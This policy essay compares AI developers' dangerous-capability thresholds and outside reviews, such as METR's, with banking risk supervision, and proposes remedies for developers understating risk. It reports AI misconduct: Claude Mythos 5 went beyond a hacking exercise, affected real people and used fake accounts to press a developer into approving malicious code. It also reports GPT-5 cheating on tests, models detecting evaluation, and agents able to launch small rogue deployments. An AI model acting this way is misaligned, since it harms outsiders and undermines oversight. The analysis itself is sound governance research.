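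Anthropic said it wanted the definition to match the threat more closely. The change could make a crossing harder or easier to declare, depending on the model. A model that helped experts but couldn't replace them might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that could replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, might cross only the new one. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 used the new definition, so they are little evidence of whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.

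An earlier edit is easier to connect with cost. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it put into effect for biology that month, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. That argument may well be right, but the edit also made the safeguards cheaper just as the company was about to need them.

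### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and focused on the High and Critical levels. It also began studying whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards or resist being shut down. OpenAI said models would soon be capable of severe harm and that it needed reliable safeguards.

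OpenAI also allowed itself to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk, and that safety experts disagreed about the new framework. Under the exception, crossing a threshold restricts a company less if a rival has crossed it first. This may be reasonable if the rival's model has already created the danger, but it also gives each company a reason to exaggerate what its rivals' models can do.

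The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI said it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument entirely unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to provide part of the response to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the risk.

Other critics were more concerned about the wording of the remaining thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized the High threshold for biology for not specifying whether a model had to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. It described the Critical threshold for hacking as extremely high, and a reposted version noted that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to a Critical model. About sixteen months later, OpenAI had such a model and had to settle many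 of the details while working on it.

The Critical threshold for AI self-improvement may be even harder to cross. AI would have to progress about five times as fast as before for several months. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this could allow roughly three years of progress before OpenAI had to respond, since seven months at five times the normal speed equals 35 months of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined how to measure a generation of progress, and that the GPT-5.5 safety document listed outside evaluators for every tracked danger except self-improvement.

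In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the timing to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. Pachocki said some of the new protections already went beyond the existing framework, so the revision could make the rules stricter. Google DeepMind made its own rules stricter in April by adding capability levels.

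### Cheap and expensive thresholds

Economic theory predicts that developers will declare crossings that cost them little and avoid declaring those that cost them a lot. Their decisions appear mostly to fit this prediction. Developers added safeguards or declared a crossing for the lower biology thresholds and for OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, and these steps didn't stop them from selling their models. Anthropic has not declared a crossing of the CB-2 or automated R&D thresholds. Astra is the clearest exception to the prediction.

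The most expensive thresholds also mark the most dangerous capabilities, which are usually the hardest to reach. As models improve, they should cross the lower thresholds first, so even a completely honest developer would produce much the same pattern in this comparison.

A better test would change how burdensome a crossing is without changing the models or the threshold's definition. Version 3.0 came close, because it made several crossings less burdensome for Anthropic. If the burden had been keeping Anthropic from declaring crossings, it should have declared some soon afterwards. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1, but Anthropic had been applying the relevant safeguards since 2025. Anthropic did not declare a crossing of CB-2, even though the required safeguards had become fairly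 modest. This is some evidence that the company believed its models were below that threshold.

But Anthropic changed the definitions and the consequences of declaring a crossing together, so their effects can't be separated. Some consequences also remained. If Anthropic declares that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It must also delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same level and it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. In August, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic was essentially in the lead, so the condition about competitors could have mattered. The company was also planning to go public that autumn, according to a news report carried by the radio station WDBO.

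### Rewards for declaring danger

The theory leaves out what a developer might gain by declaring a crossing. Anthropic designed its thresholds partly in the hope that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act. It also hoped its policy would encourage others to compete on safety. It says the policy helped inspire similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

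A company can also gain influence from evidence of danger without declaring a crossing. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic said a slowdown in global AI development would probably be good, if it were possible, and cited internal evidence that models were helping to train their successors. OpenAI's leaders then joined the call for an international watchdog. Anthropic's position is consistent with its finding that it had not crossed the automated R&D threshold, since AI could be helping with research without doubling the pace. But the company can therefore warn about self-improvement without accepting the consequences its policy attaches to a crossing.

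Declaring a model dangerous may also make it look impressive to customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Astra's designation clearly hadn't driven customers away, but they may have come because Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model, not because of the designation.

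These rewards are likely to matter most when the safeguards required after a crossing are cheap. Suppose the publicity from declaring a crossing is worth $50 million. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the developer gains by declaring a crossing even when the evidence is weak. If they cost $500 million, the publicity makes little difference. A developer could therefore exaggerate minor dangers and overlook major ones, and still look cautious because it had declared many crossings.

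In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating but chose the higher one because of uncertainty. This cautious choice may have been entirely sincere, but it was much easier to make than a decision to pause development, since Anthropic's policy mainly requires it to describe this kind of risk and its monitoring in a report.

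Karnofsky doubted that a company would gain much from a declaration that set it back. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone to raise an alarm, it would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. OpenAI got a mixed reception when it paused some training in August. 刘 (Liu) (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that some commenters dismissed the pause as marketing or suspected it was an excuse for disappointing training runs.

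OpenAI was under financial pressure at the time. Liu cites reports that its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed. This pressure made a delay more costly, which is a reason to take the pause seriously, but it also gave OpenAI more reason to want a flattering explanation for any delay. Commenters asked what evidence would let outsiders confirm that OpenAI had met its own safety requirements.

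## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' conclusions

Plosser and Santos could compare a bank's risk estimate with those of other banks that had lent to the same company. The closest equivalent for AI developers is outside review, in which people the developer doesn't employ assess its tests or its conclusions. Some reviewers have worked only from published documents, while others have spent weeks inside a company with confidential data. Reviewers have often found the developer's argument weak but have mostly accepted its conclusion about the risk.

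### Reviews of published test results

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published with new models, and concluded that the companies usually failed to explain why those results indicated safety.

OpenAI judged that its o3 model was below the High threshold for biology. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was becoming too easy to be informative. The company described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not say what result would put a model over the threshold. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI said this wasn't enough to be dangerous without saying what would be. Google DeepMind reported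 Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge but did not compare them with human scores.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

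In these examples, the published results weren't enough for a reader to reach the company's conclusion, but the conclusion may still have been right. One commenter defended Anthropic's high bar, arguing that the tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real work requires, so a good score may overstate a model's usefulness. Stein-Perlman called the elicitation examples "cherry-picked" because the companies had published too little for a systematic comparison.

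### Weak arguments for conclusions that METR accepted

METR has had much better access than Stein-Perlman, mainly at Anthropic, which publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. In its first such report, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of its internal review. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR (2026) published reviews of both versions.

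In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

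METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could fully automate it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have rejected it based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release. METR also saw material that Anthropic had left out of the report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

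The October 2026 review covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported this conclusion by arguing that the company's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm.

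Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

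Agreeing for a different reason matters, because limited abilities won't protect anyone for long. Suppose the risk of a disaster is the chance that a model could cause one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that the safeguards would fail. The developer's figures are 5%, 2% and 20%, and the reviewer's are 0.2%, 20% and 50%. Both get a risk of 0.02%. Now suppose a later model could certainly cause a disaster. If the other figures stay the same, the developer's estimate rises to 0.4% and the reviewer's to 10%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

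### Had Anthropic's rate of progress doubled?

The May and October reviews were about levels of risk. METR's November review was about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, and a company could cross it while the immediate risk of catastrophe was still low.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy sets more conditions than a simple doubling. Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can also cross the threshold if it expects a doubling that it hasn't yet observed.

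In its public August report, Anthropic said its leading indicators, which should change before finished models do, showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it thought AI had helped sustain the faster pace.

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement, which was accurate but would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2.

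METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR had unusually good evidence for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on computing, staff numbers and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models.

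Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated how much faster the score had risen since October 2025:

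| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It doesn't account for which models to include or how to scale task difficulty, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

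Anthropic's unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in its pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single sudden jump with its first Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Someone without access to them would have had much weaker evidence that the threshold was close.

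METR was even less certain about the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up experiments ten times faster may still have to wait for the results, and may learn nothing from them.

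The 80% figure also shows why the answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose progress is running at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be running at 1.2 times the old rate, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's policy uses both the past rate and the rate without AI as baselines, so careful readers could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether a threshold was crossed.

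Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

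On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic went further and said that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus for selling shares to the public. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. When it first filed the prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

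Anthropic had declared a crossing that it had ruled out, with limited confidence, in August. The August decision may still have been right, because by November the company had newer evidence and was partly relying on forecasts. METR may have influenced the change, but Anthropic had warned of an imminent crossing before METR published its criticism. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

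Like OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic's declaration counts against the idea that developers admit only to crossings that require little of them. But under its current policy, the crossing required less of Anthropic than it once would have. The company plans to record critical AI development work and test its safeguards more thoroughly. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

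Anthropic's admission that it was late to notice an earlier acceleration is more direct evidence of under-detection than anything METR found. The delay is easy to explain without assuming dishonesty, because test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished. A company that waits for the scores will always notice late.

### Reviewers who tested the models themselves

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", operating without the company's permission or control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence about how they controlled their agents. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a short news summary, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't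 make them robust enough to survive serious security measures.

The same people asked the same questions at four companies, so a difference between two companies' results is less likely to come from a difference in how hard the testers tried. The exercise didn't review the companies' own conclusions, so it can't show whether any company had been too optimistic.

Even a reviewer who runs the tests may have to rely on what the developer says. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used AI to examine its reasoning and judged that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, though it had often cheated on tests. METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading.

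The UK's AI Security Institute provides the nearest case of a government body disagreeing with a developer. In a hacking exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

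Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations in October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One possible reason is better training. Another is that the newer models more often realised they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Neither organisation was deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

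Anthropic found a mistake in one of its own searches while assembling transcripts for a review by METR. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for signs that Claude had broken into real systems, and announced three incidents in July. In August, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It said the first search had been less thorough partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

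### How independent is METR?

Most of these outside reviews come from METR. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised employee-level access to embedded evaluators such as METR and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic employs thousands.

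The financial links are less direct. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it does accept free tokens, the companies' main product. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but concedes this can't be proved. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

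METR's lack of legal power is the clearest difference from banking, although Gyges gives it the least weight. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Legal power doesn't guarantee a good check, though. JPMorgan's regulator didn't ask why the reported risk of the London Whale's office had suddenly halved, although it could have.

In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more honestly when factories stopped choosing and paying them and an independent agency repeated some of their readings. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it chose METR, and no independent body routinely repeats a sample of METR's work. METR also needs the companies' goodwill, because it can't do this kind of review without their confidential data.

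The best reply to Gyges is Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), though it wasn't written as one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgment. It would then be easier to see which evaluators were competent and tough, and harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

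Publishing the calculations is a good answer to the worry about social ties, because anyone can check them, even if a friend did them. But readers can check them only if the evidence is public too. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most influenced METR's conclusions about acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

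The companies' control over publication has varied:

| Review | What METR saw | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and confidential evidence | Non-public evidence, but it couldn't edit METR's report |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report, internal data and interviews | Non-public information |

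Anthropic could have blocked the October review, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology, but kept all of its conclusions. A veto can matter even if the company never uses it, since reviewers who know about it may soften a criticism in advance. In November, Anthropic had less formal control but removed much more, probably because METR had seen more secrets. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

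METR's record is some evidence of independence. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and choice of words, which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to do. According to Mowshowitz, it also found an acceleration that its team hadn't expected. But in its May, October and November reviews, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Anthropic loses much less from criticism of its reasoning than it would from a finding that the risk was unacceptable. METR may have agreed because the risk was low, but someone who doubts its independence can't tell that from the reviews.

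*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone concerned about extinction from AI, argues more broadly that evaluation work by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute has ended up helping the AI companies. If so, a more independent reviewer wouldn't solve the problem.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that METR staff have begun to receive employee-like access and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, as well as company computers and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which should make it less dependent on METR's opinion. But working in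 the same offices may strengthen the social ties that worry Gyges. Behn and colleagues couldn't rule out a similar closeness between German banks and their supervisors.

### How much a disagreement proves

The reviews show that several of the developers' judgments were open to dispute. The errors would show bias only if they leaned in one direction, and at first sight they do. Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as negative, missed some transcripts, got a lower RE-Bench score than METR, described 1.97 as less than 2, and had weaker monitoring than its public evidence suggested. If each of these had been equally likely to make the danger look larger or smaller, the chance of all five making it look smaller would be about 3% (1 in 32).

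That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The five cases all come from one company, and Stein-Perlman chose the RE-Bench example because it was bad. A tester who puts more effort into elicitation usually gets a higher score, so comparisons of this kind nearly always make the developer's score look too low. The reviewers also mostly examined findings that a model was safe enough and rarely looked for exaggerated dangers, so they were unlikely to find any.

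The bank studies covered many more cases, enough for Plosser and Santos to link low risk estimates to a shortage of capital. Nobody can yet look for a similar link among AI developers, because there are only a handful of outside reviews and most concern Anthropic. Reviewers would need to examine enough decisions at enough companies to see whether developers make larger errors when a crossing would have worse consequences for them.

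## Which banking remedies could work for AI safety frameworks

Supervisors limited banks' internal models without first determining whether banks had understated their risks on purpose. Governments could treat AI developers' tests the same way, because a good limit works against both wishful thinking and deceit. Five banking remedies could be adapted for AI, though a determined developer could evade each one.

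### A floor under safeguards

Basel's output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. An AI version would limit how far a developer's own tests can reduce its safeguards. Frameworks already match levels of danger with levels of protection, so a regulator could require safeguards no more than one level below what a standard outside test implies. The level that applies would be

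max(D, S − 1)

where D is the level from the developer's test and S is the level from the standard test. If the developer's test puts a model at level 1 and the standard test puts it at level 3, the developer must use the safeguards for level 2.

The floor would need a common scale, because Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold mark different abilities and lead to different safeguards. Someone would have to decide which levels are equivalent. A public body would also have to run the standard test with fixed settings, because a low token limit or a model that refuses to answer would lower S as easily as D.

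Like the banking version, this floor allows some understatement. A developer whose model belongs at level 3 could report level 2 every time without triggering the floor. A bank can understate by at most 27.5% of the standardised figure, but safety levels have no fixed size, so one step might mean an extra filter and the next might mean halting training. A regulator could allow the one-level understatement low on the scale but not at the top.

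A developer that knows the questions could defeat the floor by training its model to do badly on them, which would lower the standard result. Taylor and colleagues' contest suggests that testers might not notice. The regulator therefore needs a measure that developers can't easily lower or don't want to lower.

One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Like a bank's leverage ratio, it doesn't depend on the firm's own estimate of the risk. California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. But a fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, putting it far below the threshold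 even though it is just as dangerous.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it works, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising the token limit greatly increased models' hacking ability. A developer could exploit both gaps by training a small model on a larger model's answers and then letting it work longer on each task.

Public capability scores measure ability more directly. Developers also want these scores to be high because high scores attract customers, which doing well on a weapons test does not. A company that had just advertised a record result would struggle to explain why its model belonged at a low level. But general scores are crude. A developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data could keep its high score and get no credit for the precaution, just as a bank gets no credit under the leverage ratio for holding sound mortgages.

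Scores also go out of date, because a test can't measure further progress once the best models answer almost everything correctly. OpenAI's Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench. If a perfect score corresponds to level 3, a later model that belongs at level 5 will still get an S of 3, and the floor will require only level 2. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without making models more dangerous. Regulators kept much the same broad risk weights for almost 20 years under Basel I, but an AI regulator would probably have to revise its standard test at least once a year, and a developer could weaken the floor by delaying the revision.

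### Scoring developers' predictions

Supervisors back-test a trading desk by counting the days when it lost more than its model predicted. For a similar check, AI developers would have to state the probability that each of their AI models has crossed each threshold. Outsiders would later determine which thresholds each model had crossed and compare the results with the stated probabilities.

If a developer makes 20 independent judgments that a model has a 5% chance of having crossed a threshold, and those judgments are accurate, about one of the models should have crossed. Four or more crossings would occur only 1.6% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the developer had been too optimistic. Fewer crossings would be weak evidence that it had been accurate, as the table shows.

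| True chance of a crossing in each case | Chance of four or more crossings in 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 25% | 77% |

A developer that understated the chance by a factor of three would therefore pass about two times in three.

The judgments also won't be independent. A developer might reach 20 judgments by assessing five models against four thresholds each, with the same team and methods. In the extreme case, each model crosses either all four thresholds or none. An honest developer would then have four or more crossings about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5), so a regulator that punished developers for that many crossings would often punish honest ones for bad luck.

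A more basic difficulty is deciding which models crossed a threshold, since nobody automatically finds out that a model could have helped build a weapon. The developer could keep a copy of each model so that outsiders could retest it a year later with better tools. Retesting would catch only some crossings, so the developer's record would look better than it was.

Developers could instead predict test results. For example, before an outside team tests a model on a set of hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, the developer could state the chance that the model will solve more than 20% of them. The result would arrive within days, as it does on a trading desk, and a regulator could collect many predictions a year. The regulator could use them to check whether the developer understood its model's abilities, but not whether 20% was the right threshold.

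Fines based on these predictions probably wouldn't be enough. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0, so lower scores are better. A developer that believes the chance of a crossing is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.1825 if it reports 5%. If reporting 20% would cost it $500 million in safeguards and delay, a regulator would have to charge more than $22 billion per point (500 million divided by 0.0225) to make the honest forecast less expensive.

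A more practical penalty comes from the new rules for trading desks, under which a desk loses its internal model after too many exceptions. A developer with four surprise crossings in 20 could likewise have to accept the level from the standard test instead of relying on its own tests.

Developers could still pass by adding easy cases to their record. If 16 of the 20 judgments concern models with almost no chance of crossing and the other four concern models with a 25% chance, the expected number of crossings is still about one, the same as if all 20 models had a 5% chance. A developer that estimated 5% each time would look well calibrated despite understating the risk fivefold for the four dangerous models. Banks' trading models also looked misleadingly accurate when researchers averaged calm years with the financial crisis. A regulator could score the most capable models separately to reduce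 this problem, but it would then have even fewer cases to assess.

### Several testers and one model

Some of the best evidence that banks understate risk comes from comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower. This method suits AI models well because a developer can give several teams exact copies of a model. Each team would submit its result before seeing the others', and a regulator would publish all of them next to the developer's own.

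The benefit of using several teams depends on how the regulator combines their results. If each of three teams independently has a 60% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, acting on any alarm catches 94% of crossings and wrongly flags 14% of safe models. Requiring two teams to agree cuts false alarms to under 1% but catches only 65% of crossings, barely more than one team alone. Acting on any alarm seems better where a missed crossing could kill many people. The regulator could then ask the teams to explain the alarm before imposing the most expensive safeguards.

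In practice, disagreements between test results are hard to interpret. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Reproducing a test can require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Two teams might also disagree just because one built a better scaffold, the software around the model that helps it carry out tasks.

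If every team had to use the same tools, their results would be comparable, but they would all miss the same things. As a compromise, each team could run a common test and then spend the rest of its time using methods of its own choice. The common test would show whether the developer had reported its score correctly, and the additional testing would show how much the developer's methods had missed. Because a badly run test usually makes a model look weaker than it is, the highest valid score is normally a better guide to danger than the average.

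Rival companies have the skill to test each other's models and a strong incentive to look hard for threshold crossings. But they would learn each other's secrets, and two companies that test each other regularly could tacitly agree not to look too closely. Public institutes avoid that problem but need staff, computing power and secure storage for the model weights.

A developer could defeat outside testing by choosing testers it expects to be lenient, allowing them only a few days, or giving them a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. A law would have to specify who tests, which version they test and for how long.

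### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have taken up outside review more readily than any other remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September 2026 on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators' "supervisors" sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

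There is a good case for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. The Hugging Face breach happened much earlier in development. The danger can also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone won't reveal. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator.

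The comparison with bank supervisors is much less convincing. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected to it in a CNBC interview reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Examiners at a large American bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace managers, but Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. In extreme cases, the authorities can also close a bank. Hill said that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they look a lot like an internal compliance department.

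Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models for major developers, confirmed in the same report that evaluators have no veto. But he said they can find risks the developer missed and make sure it knows about them before it decides whether to release a model. This helps if most missed crossings are honest mistakes, but much less if the company would prefer not to find them.

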